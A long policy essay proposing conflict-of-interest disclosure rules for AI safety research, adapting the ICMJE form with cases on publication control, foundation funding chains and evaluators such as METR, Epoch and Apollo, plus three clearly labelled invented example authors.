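In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The company had allegedly blocked research that showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, and a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT that might have looked like an attack on OpenAI.

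DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and said it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. The reply confirms that the rules had changed but doesn't show whether DeepMind suppressed unfavourable safety results. The sources were anonymous, and a rejected author may blame politics for a decision made for other reasons.

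*WIRED* reported something similar about OpenAI in December 2025. Its sources said the company had become reluctant to publish economic research with negative findings, such as possible job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left, had written to colleagues that his team was turning into an advocacy arm of the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects, but that as a leading developer it should also build solutions. A spokesperson said OpenAI had expanded its economic research.

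Employees can rarely publish such work on their own. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies generally require their scientists to sign confidentiality agreements and get approval before publishing. They think the few leaks so far, mostly about Meta's research on young users, point to much more hidden work. That is plausible, but no one can tell from the leaks how much more. Meta has said that if it deleted any research data, it did so to protect children's privacy.

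Companies can also publish a successful test without disclosing the unsuccessful ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study led by Shivalika Singh, found that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the best score would overstate their quality because it would have benefited most from luck. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study and said their published policy allowed private testing before release.

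A disclosure form can't uncover a paper that a developer blocked, but it can include an item on unpublished tests that address the same question as a published result. The item has to be narrow because a large developer may run thousands of tests a week. Authors should report the tests they know of that address the paper's main claim and were run on the same model or an earlier version.

### The cases under ICMJE's form and rules

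The table shows how each case would have looked in a medical journal. Its last column applies the ICMJE's rules that authors should have access to the data and that sponsors may not interfere with publication.

| Case | What the form would show | What it would miss | Result under ICMJE's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2024 | OpenAI's funding, if the contract allowed an answer | OpenAI's access to problems and answers; its oral promise not to train on them | Authors had the data, but hiding the funder breaches the duty to disclose |
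| METR's study of Anthropic | Free tokens, and perhaps office space and access | Anthropic's right to redact, and how much it removed | Passes on data access; fails on publication if read strictly |
| METR's report on four companies | Access to the companies' models | The silent exit; redactions that METR did not flag | The exit option gave each company a way to interfere |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Access to models | Agreed scope, redaction and requests for delay | Depends on the length of the delay and what OpenAI removes |
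| AVERI's audit of Gemini | Nothing, unless AVERI submits a paper | The audit's results | AVERI graded its own test, but its report is confidential |
| Research allegedly held back at DeepMind and OpenAI | Nothing | That the research exists | No paper for the rules to apply to |

If journals applied the ban on interference strictly, they could not publish METR's study of Anthropic. Copying the ban unchanged would be a mistake, because readers would lose a useful estimate with little effect on Anthropic. Medicine can have a stricter rule because the full results of a drug trial rarely help anyone do harm, whereas details of how to speed up AI development or get past a safeguard might. But a company can describe almost any embarrassing fact as sensitive, and an editor can't check. Redaction should therefore come with a statement of what kind of material is missing, the company's reason, and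 preferably an outside reader. Conferences should treat a veto more strictly than redaction, and refuse papers whose authors needed a developer's permission to report an unfavourable result, unless the authors work for that developer and say so.

### Quoting the contract or using a checklist

Authors could disclose these terms by quoting the contract, since the exact clause shows how far a right extends. For example, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from METR's study. On a yes-or-no form, that broad power would look the same as a right to remove only passwords.

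But many contracts are confidential, and a quoted clause often depends on definitions 20 pages earlier. Authors could quote only the most reassuring sentence. Oral promises, such as OpenAI's to Epoch, leave no text to quote. A chair with several hundred safety papers couldn't compare that many extracts.

A checklist is quick to complete and easy to compare, and it prompts authors to mention terms they might not think of, such as a silent exit. But people can answer it too literally. If a contract lets a company "request" a delay, an author who waited three months at the company's request could still truthfully tick "No" when asked whether the company had the power to delay publication. The form should therefore require authors to report what happened as well as what the contract allowed.

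The form should also ask about every redaction before asking which ones were important. METR opened the *Frontier Risk Report* by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report later explains that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without such a note. The opening statement was accurate by METR's standard, but many readers would have taken it to mean that almost nothing was missing.

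The best choice is a checklist with a sentence of explanation for every "Yes", plus a right for the editor to read the contract in confidence. In November 2024, FrontierMath could have disclosed most of what its readers later felt misled about in two sentences: "OpenAI paid for this benchmark, owns its problems, and can see most of the problems and answers. It has promised orally not to train on them."

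### A role-of-funder statement for AI research

The wording below would replace ICMJE's item on equipment and services where an AI company is involved, and extend its role-of-funder statement. The authors complete it once for the whole paper. "Company" means any AI company that funded the work, supplied a model or other help, or employs one of the authors.

> **Support in kind.** List any credits, computing, user accounts, early or special model access, workspace and staff help that a company provided for this work. Give the list price of credits and computing, and the date any continuing access ends. Describe what company staff did.
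>
> **Control of the study.** State who chose the questions, who ran the tests and on whose computers. Did a company limit what you could study? Had the maker of any tested model seen the test questions or answers? Which authors examined the raw results, and can they still do so?
>
> **Say over publication.** Could a company (a) read this text before publication, (b) delay it or ask you to, (c) remove or change passages, (d) stop publication, (e) withdraw from the study without your being able to say so, or (f) forbid you to reveal its support or these terms? Answer "Yes", "No" or "I am not free to answer" for each, and include oral agreements. For each "Yes", describe the limits of the right and say whether the company used it.
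>
> **Redactions.** If a company removed anything, state what kind of material it was, the reason given, and which conclusions depend on it. Say whether anyone independent of the company has read the full version.
>
> **Unpublished tests.** Describe any tests you know of but have not reported here that address this paper's main claim, on the same model or an earlier version. Say whether their results agree with yours. Authors employed by the developer should ask the team responsible for the model before answering.

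## Declaring foundation money, family, future jobs and convictions

Few people would dispute that an author should declare a salary from an AI developer, shares in it, or its right to block the paper. People disagree about ties that are more remote or more personal, such as a grant from a foundation whose donor owns Anthropic shares, a spouse at OpenAI, a job application to Google DeepMind, or a long-held belief that AI could wipe out humanity. Any of these might influence a paper, but so might an author's politics and friendships, and no form can list everything.

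Authors can usually decide whether to declare a tie by asking whether a named body would gain or lose from the paper's result, and whether they can state the tie as a fact that someone else could in principle check. Authors already have to consider whose interests a paper may affect for the ICMJE form. Requiring a checkable fact as well keeps out feelings and guesses about other people's motives. This test is only for ties outside the work, since authors should always name whoever paid for the paper itself.

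### From Good Ventures to an evaluator

Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the foundation has no staff, and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker they co-founded under the name Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has reportedly since moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle. An organisation that tests Claude with funding from Coefficient Giving therefore has an indirect tie to Anthropic, which makes Claude. A good test result wouldn't make Moskovitz richer, but it might increase the money available to give away.

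An author can check parts of such a chain. American private foundations file a public tax return each year, Form 990-PF, that lists their investments and grants. But the return can appear more than a year late, and it may show only the name of a fund that holds the shares. The recipient's website is usually a quicker source for grants.

This chain may not reach METR, whose website doesn't name Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though that list isn't exhaustive. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the money behind AI safety groups, reports that METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and that METR then deliberately found other donors. The essay mentions no current grant.

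METR has similar ties through other funders. It thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's 2021 funding round. METR also thanks Schmidt Sciences, whose founder Eric Schmidt invested in the same round.

METR has responded by restricting who may donate. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, it would accept donations from developers' employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Under that wording, an Anthropic engineer could still give to a pooled fund whose managers then chose to support METR.

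The funding chain from Good Ventures is much easier to see at Epoch AI, which publishes benchmark results for Claude and its rivals. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a general grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and about $34.6 million in total since March 2025. Epoch publishes the dates and amounts, so its authors could declare this tie in one sentence.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes $336 million first as the amount Coefficient Giving has directed to AI safety research since 2017, and later as its spending on all causes since 2011. The second description can't be right, because The Next Web puts the grant-maker's total since 2014 at about $7 billion. The first is plausible, but it covers every kind of AI safety research, so it would be wrong to cite the figure as money for evaluators.

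Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite approach to METR. It explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks developers to pay a fair market price for evaluations. It refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and any other grant or investment from a company it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in that company do not take part in the evaluation. Apollo's authors therefore have a direct financial tie that even the ICMJE form would cover, which readers may find easier to interpret than METR's list of foundations.

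How much an indirect financial interest matters depends on the proportions. Suppose a foundation keeps 5% of its assets in a developer's shares and provides 30% of an evaluator's budget. If the share price falls by 10% and the foundation cuts its grants in line with its assets, the evaluator loses 0.15% of its budget. If the foundation instead keeps 80% of its assets in the shares and provides 60% of the budget, the evaluator loses 4.8%, which could force a small organisation to cut a job. The evaluator may worry more that a funder who dislikes its findings won't renew the grant, a risk that has little to do with the share price.

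Foundations with most of their assets in developers' shares may soon be common. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the two likely main channels for the new philanthropic money. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. The Next Web concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the valuations of frontier AI companies.

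Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that even $40 billion a year in new giving would be less than a tenth of American philanthropy. That offers little reassurance about AI safety, which has few other large funders. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* is more reassuring. It reports that gifts of legitimately earned equity would not be clawed back after a crash, unlike grants from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, so an evaluator that already has the cash depends on the share price only for its next grant.

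### The UN's panel on AI

The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel to assess AI's opportunities and risks. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

The UN had expected some conflicts of interest, and acknowledging them is not an admission of bias. The resolution that created the panel, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members to keep doing so. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on safeguards, including recusal, where necessary.

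Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report contained no declarations of members' interests. That report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. They want the UN to publish full declarations, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change instead has a committee review its experts' forms in confidence.

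The UN's *FAQ* describes the disclosure requirement as a safeguard of the panel's impartiality. Confidential forms can serve that purpose if officials act on them, but readers can't use them to judge for themselves, which is why medical journals publish theirs.

Members' ties also vary widely in strength. One co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, founded the nonprofit LawZero. It raised nearly $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, according to *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025). Two other members work for AI companies. CTV News identifies Joelle Barral as a senior director at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal research scientist at Microsoft.

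All three ties pass the test, but a salary from Google is much stronger than a donation to Bengio's nonprofit from someone who invested in Anthropic. A phrase like "ties to AI companies" would hide that difference. Bengio could write, "LawZero, which I co-lead, has received donations from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic."

### How far to trace the money

Tracing money far enough connects almost every researcher to an AI company. For example, METR's supporters include people from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. It would be absurd for METR's authors to report what their donors' employer owns.

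Authors should trace their funding back no more than two steps, first to whoever funds them or their employer, and then to whoever supplies most of that funder's money. If either has a stake in an AI company, authors should declare it and stop there. An Epoch author would name Coefficient Giving, then Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. A METR author whose work the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported would name the fund, then Tallinn's stake. The search should also stop at any individual donor, so authors would not need to trace donations back to Jane Street.

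The form needs a threshold to exclude small funders, or an author at a nonprofit with 40 donors would have to research them all. A reasonable rule covers funders that paid for the work or provided at least 10% of the employer's income in its last financial year. The exact percentage is a matter of judgment, but 1% would produce long lists and 50% would miss most of the funders that an organisation depends on. Universities are so large that the research group's income is a better base. An organisation could list the funders above the threshold once a year and publish the list for its authors to copy.

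Pooled funds are harder to cover with a disclosure rule. Kahl describes a British research programme, the Alignment Project, with £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners. The programme awarded LawZero up to £697,756. If a developer provided 40% of such a fund and the government 60%, a rule that authors declare only their main source of money would leave out the developer. Authors should therefore name any AI company that contributed to a pooled fund, whatever its share.

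### The philosophers' open letter

In July 2026, the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to require authors to disclose conflicts of interest. Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* quotes the letter's list of ties to disclose. The financial ties are employment, consulting, research funding and investments. The non-financial ties are current and former affiliations, unpaid writing or consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies.

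The letter had about 170 signatures when O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons in a blog post, *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*. They give the example of soda companies that pay for work on exercise to draw attention away from their product. They write that technology companies now fund a lot of AI ethics, and that philosophy has almost no disclosure norms.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter and has industry ties, raised practical objections in the comments. Lin couldn't work out who had sponsored 20 years of conference trips. Lin also asked why the argument for disclosure wouldn't extend to religion, party membership or voting records, which can equally reveal motivated reasoning. Another objection was that someone may use the declarations against the author if governments and the public can read them. Lin suggested that journals start with disclosures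 that the law requires or that don't go against academic norms.

O'Connor replied that the burden did not justify leaving industry influence hidden. He added that companies differ from churches and parties because they are often protecting a dangerous product. Lin thought that religions and parties sometimes do the same. Callender doubted that any fixed line exists, and gave the example of lavish AI ethics conferences in Hawaii, open only to people who had never called for regulation. Paid travel to those conferences would look like a perk, even if paid travel to ordinary ones doesn't.

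Lin is right about the 20 years, but a 36-month look-back period mostly solves that problem. Lin's point about religion and politics is stronger. O'Connor's reply depends on a claim about how companies behave, and an author filling in a form shouldn't have to decide whether a church or a company is more dangerous.

Victor Kumar (2026) raises a different objection in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. Kumar supports disclosing industry funding but thinks the letter overlooks larger sources of bias. The Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities, decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants, and some academics say they twist their research to fit. Kumar argues that AI's critics also have incentives. Journals are more likely to publish a paper that finds fault with AI, and chatbots have made professors' teaching harder and may lower their status. Kumar ends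 the essay by declaring a grant from the John Templeton Foundation and another funder.

Kumar concluded that a few industry-funded enthusiasts barely affect a literature that is mostly hostile to AI. Callender answered that biased work can do damage even when it is rare. Public and charitable money paid for most of the research linking smoking to cancer, yet a small amount of industry-backed work misled the public. Kumar replied that professional and social pressures distort philosophy more, in the other direction, and doubted that disclosure would do much.

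Callender has the stronger argument about numbers, because a legislator who wants a friendly expert needs only one. Kumar's point about funders is also right, and a form can address it by asking for every funder of the work, including Mellon and Open Philanthropy. But if nearly all philosophers face the same incentives as AI's critics, declaring those incentives would put the same statement on every paper, which wouldn't help readers tell one author from another.

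Some of the disagreement is about what comes after disclosure. Kumar fears that journals will ban authors with industry money, or that colleagues will shun them. Callender said the letter asks only for transparency, though he thinks cutting ties can be right in special cases, such as tobacco and public health. An editor who adopts a form could ease Kumar's fear by stating that a declared tie is not grounds for rejection.

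### The same dispute in medicine

Medical researchers have argued about this for longer. In 2016, Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy objected to treating beliefs, training and personal experience as conflicts of interest. They argued that everyone has such interests and nobody can get rid of them, so listing them makes a drug company's payment look like one influence among many. Treating them as conflicts can also become a pretext for excluding people because of who they are. For example, someone might argue that a researcher with a disability is too involved to study it.

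Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth replied to such arguments in 2018. They think loyalty, ambition and conviction can harm research and patients as badly as money can, and are often impossible to separate from financial interests. A scientist who defends a theory may be protecting a reputation that also brings in grants.

Both sides have a point, because Wiersma and colleagues describe what can bias research, whereas Bero and Grundy mainly worry about what happens when institutions try to regulate bias. A form is a poor tool for finding every bias. The two-part test is therefore closer to Bero and Grundy's position, but it includes non-financial ties that an author can state as plainly as a consulting fee.

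### Spouses and friends

Holden Karnofsky's case shows why disclosures should include family ties. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, directed its AI strategy and was an unpaid adviser to METR. In an older version of its page *Holden Karnofsky*, METR disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. METR now lists him as a former adviser, and he joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025.

The ICMJE form would have covered this marriage only under its open question about other interests. Yet the marriage easily passes the test, because Anthropic could gain or lose from METR's findings and a marriage is a matter of record. The couple's finances strengthen the case for declaring it, because one spouse's shares usually support the whole household. The US Public Health Service rule counts the interests of a scientist's spouse and dependent children for this reason.

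ICMJE dropped its question about family in 2010 after complaints. A spouse hasn't agreed to appear in the author's paper, but the author can protect the spouse's privacy by writing "a member of my household works for OpenAI" without a name or job title. The question should cover only spouses, partners and dependent children. Adult siblings and parents rarely share their money with the author, and many people don't know what stock their siblings own.

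Close friendships fail the second part of the test. Two colleagues who have lunch every week may disagree about whether they are close friends, and no editor could settle it. In a small field, many authors have friends at several developers, so a "yes" would tell readers little. Kumar, who accepts most of the letter, also thinks its clause on close personal relationships goes too far. Friendships matter more in choosing reviewers, and the conferences' lists of recent co-authors already include some of these friends.

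### Hopes of being hired

Many young safety researchers would like to work for a frontier developer. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at Anthropic may hesitate to publish a harsh paper about Claude, or may write one to attract Anthropic's attention. But no one can check whether a student has such a hope, and if most students do, asking about it would only separate those who admit it from those who don't.

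American ethics rules treat federal officials as seeking employment once they approach a company about a job, and generally bar them from working on matters that affect that company. A disclosure form can use the same threshold, with authors declaring any application, negotiation or accepted offer between starting the work and publishing it.

Two British cases show how public bodies deal with moves to Anthropic. A committee reviewed former prime minister Rishi Sunak's paid job as a senior adviser there, under rules meant to protect the integrity of government (ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025)). In September 2026, Matt Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds research, after joining the company. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that the safeguards lasted five days and that members of parliament wanted to know how anyone had cleared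 the conflict. Authors have far less power than a prime minister or an agency chair, so declaring the job should usually be enough.

An author applying for a job may not want their current employer to find out. The form should let authors tell only the editor, who can publish a statement without names, such as "One author was in employment talks with a company whose model this paper tests." The author should update the answer before publication, because job offers often arrive during the months of review.

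### Beliefs about AI risk

Convictions can bias a researcher's judgment even without a company's money. Someone who has believed for ten years that advanced models will deceive people may count an ambiguous answer as deception, while someone who thinks the danger is hype may score the same answer as a harmless mistake.

Financial ties are also a poor guide to what people believe. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that company leaders who warn about AI aren't doing so to sell it. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before the company existed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. This is good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can also be biased, and Anthropic can still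 profit from a belief Amodei already held.

Beliefs should nevertheless stay off the form. No named body stands to gain from an author's estimate that the risk is 20%, and the estimate may change next month. *Science* asks authors about relevant personal beliefs, as Lin noted, but almost every author in AI safety has a view on the risk. Opponents could use the answers to dismiss papers they dislike without reading them. Readers can usually learn an author's beliefs from the author's other writing.

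Asking about roles is a better way to capture strong convictions. An unpaid board member of a group that campaigns to pause AI has a tie to a named organisation, and the results of their paper could help or hurt its campaign. The same is true of an adviser to an industry lobby. ICMJE's item on leadership roles in committees and advocacy groups already covers both, paid or unpaid, and an adapted form should keep it.

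### Recommended wording

These three questions would go with the earlier ones on employment and equity. "AI company" means the same as it does in those questions, and each author answers separately.

> **Indirect funding.** Name any funder that paid for your work on this paper, or that provided at least 10% of your employer's income in its last financial year. At a university, use your research group's income. If the funder, or the source of most of its money, is publicly known to have a stake in an AI company, name the holder and the company. For a pooled fund, also name any AI company that contributed to it. Do not trace the money further, or beyond an individual donor. **Household.** If your spouse, partner or dependent child works for an AI company or holds equity in one, name the company and describe the tie, using the same bands for equity. You do not have to name the person. **Future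 work.** If you have applied for a job or contract with an AI company, discussed one, or accepted an offer since you began this work, name the company and say how far things went. You may answer to the editor in confidence. Update your answer before publication.

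## An adapted form, filled in for three authors

Some of the questions recommended so far overlap with items on the ICMJE form, and others concern facts that are the same for every author of a paper, so they can't simply be added to the end of the form. The draft below, which no journal or conference has tried, therefore has a Part A for each author and a Part B that the authors complete once for the whole paper.

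| ICMJE item | Decision | Place in the adapted form |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Support for the manuscript | Reworded | B1 and B2, which cover employers as well as third parties |
| 2. Grants or contracts | Kept | A5 |
| 3. Royalties or licences | Reworded | A7, with patents |
| 4. Consulting fees | Reworded | A2, which adds red-teaming, bounties and unpaid work |
| 5. Payment for lectures and similar work | Reworded | A6 |
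| 6. Expert testimony | Kept | A8 |
| 7. Meetings and travel | Reworded | A6 |
| 8. Patents | Reworded | A7 |
| 9. Data safety monitoring or advisory board | Dropped | Advice to AI companies goes under A2, other advisory roles under A9 |
| 10. Leadership roles | Reworded | A9, which adds advisers |
| 11. Stock or stock options | Reworded | A3, with a band for the value |
| 12. Equipment, gifts and services | Reworded | B2 for this work, A6 for other work |
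| 13. Other interests | Reworded | A13, limited to facts that someone could check |
| New for each author | Added | A1 employment, A4 restrictive agreements, A10 indirect funding, A11 household, A12 future work |
| New for the paper | Added | B3 control of the study, B4 say over publication, B5 redactions, B6 unpublished tests |

The question about expert testimony is relevant to AI safety research too, because someone paid by a developer's opponents to testify has an interest that questions about work for AI companies would not cover.

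### The draft form

The questions are short, and the longer wording recommended above can serve as instructions.

> **Scope.** Declare ties to every AI company, whether or not the work mentions it, and to any other body whose interests the work could affect. An AI company develops or sells general-purpose AI models, or owns a substantial stake in a company that does. Unless a question says otherwise, cover the 36 months before you submitted or first posted the work, whichever came earlier. Answer every question, writing "None" if you have nothing to declare. If in doubt, list the tie.
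>
> **Part A: each author**
>
> - **A1. Employment.** Which AI companies employed you, and between which dates? Include your current employer.
> - **A2. Other work.** What work did you do for an AI company as a consultant, adviser, red-teamer, evaluator or contractor, paid or unpaid? Who received the money? Does your employer have similar contracts?
> - **A3. Equity.** In which AI companies do you hold, or expect to receive, shares or any other right whose value follows the company's? For each, choose a band: up to $5,000; up to $100,000; up to $1 million; more than $1 million; no recent price. Say if any of it is unvested or pledged to charity. Leave out diversified funds whose investments you do not choose.
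> - **A4. Restrictive agreements.** Does any agreement limit your freedom to criticise an AI company, or let the company cancel your equity or block its sale? You may reply "I am not free to answer".
> - **A5. Grants and contracts.** Who gave you grants or contracts for other work?
> - **A6. Fees, travel and gifts.** What else did you receive for other work, such as lecture fees, travel, gifts, computing credits or special model access?
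> - **A7. Intellectual property.** Which patents, royalties or licences do you have or expect?
> - **A8. Expert testimony.** Who paid you for expert testimony?
> - **A9. Roles.** In which other boards, societies, committees or advocacy groups are you a leader or adviser, paid or unpaid?
> - **A10. Indirect funding.** Who funded your work on this paper, or provided at least 10% of your employer's income last year (or your research group's income, if you work at a university)? Is any of these funders, or its main source of money, publicly known to have a stake in an AI company? Did an AI company contribute to a pooled fund?
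> - **A11. Household.** Does your spouse, partner or dependent child work for an AI company or hold equity in one? Use the bands in A3.
> - **A12. Future work.** Since you began this work, have you applied for, discussed or accepted a job or contract with an AI company? You may tell the editor in confidence.
> - **A13. Anything else.** Do you have any other verifiable tie to a body that could gain or lose from this work?
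>
> **Part B: once for the paper**
>
> - **B1. Funding.** Who has paid for this work since you began to plan it? Include the authors' employers.
> - **B2. Support in kind.** What credits, computing, model access, workspace or staff help did an AI company provide? Give list prices where they exist, and the date any continuing access ends.
> - **B3. Control of the study.** Who chose the questions and ran the tests, and on whose computers? Did a company limit what you could study? Did it see the test questions or answers? Which authors examined the raw results, and can they still do so?
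> - **B4. Rights over publication.** Could a company (a) read the text first, (b) delay it or ask you to delay it, (c) change it, (d) stop it, (e) withdraw from the study without letting you say so, or (f) forbid you to reveal its support or these terms? Which of these rights did it use? You may reply "I am not free to answer".
> - **B5. Redactions.** What did a company remove, and why? Which conclusions depend on it? Has anyone independent of the company read the full version?
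> - **B6. Unpublished tests.** What unpublished tests of the main claim do you know of, on the same model or an earlier version? Do their results agree with yours?

Part A has 13 questions, as many as the ICMJE form, and Part B has six. In A3 and A4, authors must declare any tie that still exists, no matter when it began.

Economists already answer some of the questions in Part B. The American Economic Association's *Disclosure Policy* requires authors in its journals to disclose whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before it circulated. They must also report in-kind support, such as access to data, and say whether a nondisclosure agreement covers it. The association's *Disclosure Examples* apply the review rule even when a data owner only wants to check that the paper reveals nothing confidential. AI developers often give the same reason for wanting to see a draft.

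The equity bands have less support in medicine. Darren Taichman, lead author of ICMJE's 2020 proposal, told MDedge that it is hard to agree on "what's an important amount". Bands avoid that problem because they have no minimum. The "no recent price" option comes from the Public Health Service rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), which lets institutions report that an interest has no value they can readily determine. This option suits a founder's shares in a startup that has never raised money.

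### A developer's employee

The three authors below are invented. Each submits a paper in December 2026 about a model made by Company X, and the professor's paper also covers a rival, Company Y. All three fill in the ICMJE form carefully, which favors that form in the comparison. On both forms, they answer "None" or "No" to any item not shown in the tables.

The employee joined Company X in February 2026. The company promised the employee 12,000 stock units, none of which vest in the first year. At the latest tender offer price of $120 a share, the units are worth $1.44 million. The paper, which has four authors from Company X, reports that a new safeguard halves the rate of dangerous answers.

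| ICMJE form | Adapted form | What only the adapted form reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Company X, salary and computing | B1: Company X, salaries. B2: computing with a list price of $40,000 | The value of the computing |
| No item | A1: Company X, since February 2026 | The start date |
| 11: Company X, stock units | A3: Company X, more than $1 million, all unvested | The size of the stake, and that the author would lose it by leaving now |
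| No item | B3: Company X's staff chose the questions and ran the tests on its computers. Two authors examined the raw results and still have access | Who controlled the study |
| No item | B4: "Yes" to (a), (b), (c) and (d). Company X delayed the paper by two weeks | That the company could have stopped the paper |
| No item | B6: Two earlier versions of the safeguard had no effect on this model | The two failures |

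The two failures are probably the most useful new fact for readers, who might want to see the experiment repeated before they rely on it. The equity band matters less, and only the editor would see it, because the published statement would combine the four colleagues' answers about equity.

### A professor with API credits

The professor compares how often the models of Companies X and Y help users write phishing emails. Company X gave $8,000 of API credits through an academic programme, and a public grant paid for everything else, including the queries to Company Y's model. The professor interned at Company Y as a doctoral student until October 2024.

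| ICMJE form | Adapted form | What only the adapted form reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Public grant; Company X, API credits | B1: Public grant. B2: Company X, $8,000 of credits, no end date | The amount, and that access continues |
| No item | A1: Company Y, internship, June to October 2024 | The tie to the second company |
| No item | A10: Public grant, no known stake in an AI company | That the main funder has no known stake |
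| No item | B3: The authors chose the questions and ran the tests on university computers. Neither company saw the questions beforehand. All authors examined the raw results and still have them | That the companies had no control |
| No item | B4: "Yes" to (a). Company X received the draft 14 days early and asked for no changes | The right to read the draft, and its limits |

The professor could have mentioned the internship under ICMJE's item 13, but nothing on that form prompts authors to think about past jobs. Readers of the adapted form learn about one more tie, but they also have better reason to trust the result. From the ICMJE form alone, they would know that Company X helped pay for a comparison with its rival and might reasonably suspect that Company X had influenced the choice of tests.

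### An evaluator with foundation money

The evaluator works for a nonprofit that tested Company X's model before release. Foundation F paid for the study and provides 35% of the nonprofit's income. The foundation also owns shares in Company X.

| ICMJE form | Adapted form | What only the adapted form reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Foundation F, grant; Company X, early model access | B1: Foundation F. B2: Company X, three weeks of early access; one of its engineers repaired a test script | The length of access and the engineer's help |
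| No item | A10: Foundation F, which holds shares in Company X | The link between the funder and the tested company |
| No item | B3: The evaluator ran the tests on Company X's computers. Company X limited the study to cyberattacks and did not see the questions. Two authors examined the raw results but no longer have access | That nobody looked for deception or other risks, and that the authors can't recheck the data |
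| No item | B4: "Yes" to (a), (b) and (c). Company X could ask for a delay but did not | The rights over the text |
| No item | B5: Company X removed two paragraphs on how the model got past a safeguard, citing security. No conclusion depends on them. Nobody independent has read them | The redaction and the reason for it |

The ICMJE form names both Foundation F and Company X, but readers have no reason to connect them. The adapted form shows the connection, but not how much of the foundation's wealth is in Company X shares.

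In all three examples, Part B supplies most of the new information. An editor who can't persuade authors to accept the whole form should start with Part B. One person can complete it, and it contains no questions about private finances.

### Look-back period

The main alternative to 36 months is 24, which the Association of American Medical Colleges, or AAMC (2021), recommends in a framework written with the medical journal *JAMA* and three other organisations. They argue that readers learn little from a tie that ended more than two years before acceptance, and that a shorter period makes the list manageable. But under their framework, authors must declare every tie to medicine, health care or the life sciences and then mark those relevant to the article, so a cardiologist could have dozens to declare.

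The adapted form mostly concerns AI companies, so the lists should be short enough to cover a third year. A 24-month limit would also have left out the internship in the professor's case, which ended 26 months before submission. The editor can borrow part of AAMC's idea by printing ties to the makers of the tested models first.

Authors should sometimes declare older ties too. In one of the AEA examples, an economist last consulted for a company four years ago but is now writing a paper with data from that job, and must disclose the consulting because it supplied the data. Similarly, an AI researcher who based a paper on a dataset from a job at OpenAI should list the dataset under B2, however long ago the job ended.

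### Updates when ties change

On its previous form, ICMJE told authors that journals would ask them to confirm or update their statements at acceptance. AAMC recommends allowing updates until publication and publishing a correction if someone finds an omission later.

Authors should confirm their answers when they submit the final version of a conference paper and each time they post a new version of a preprint. If an author first discusses a job after the final version appears, the paper needs no correction, since the job can't have influenced the text. But it does need one if the discussions began earlier and the author didn't disclose them.

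System cards and leaderboards can stay in use for a long time while their publishers keep editing them. Under the Public Health Service rule, institutions that post financial conflicts online must add any newly identified conflict within 60 days, review the page at least once a year, and show the date of the information. A leaderboard could follow the same schedule.

### A summary for 60 authors

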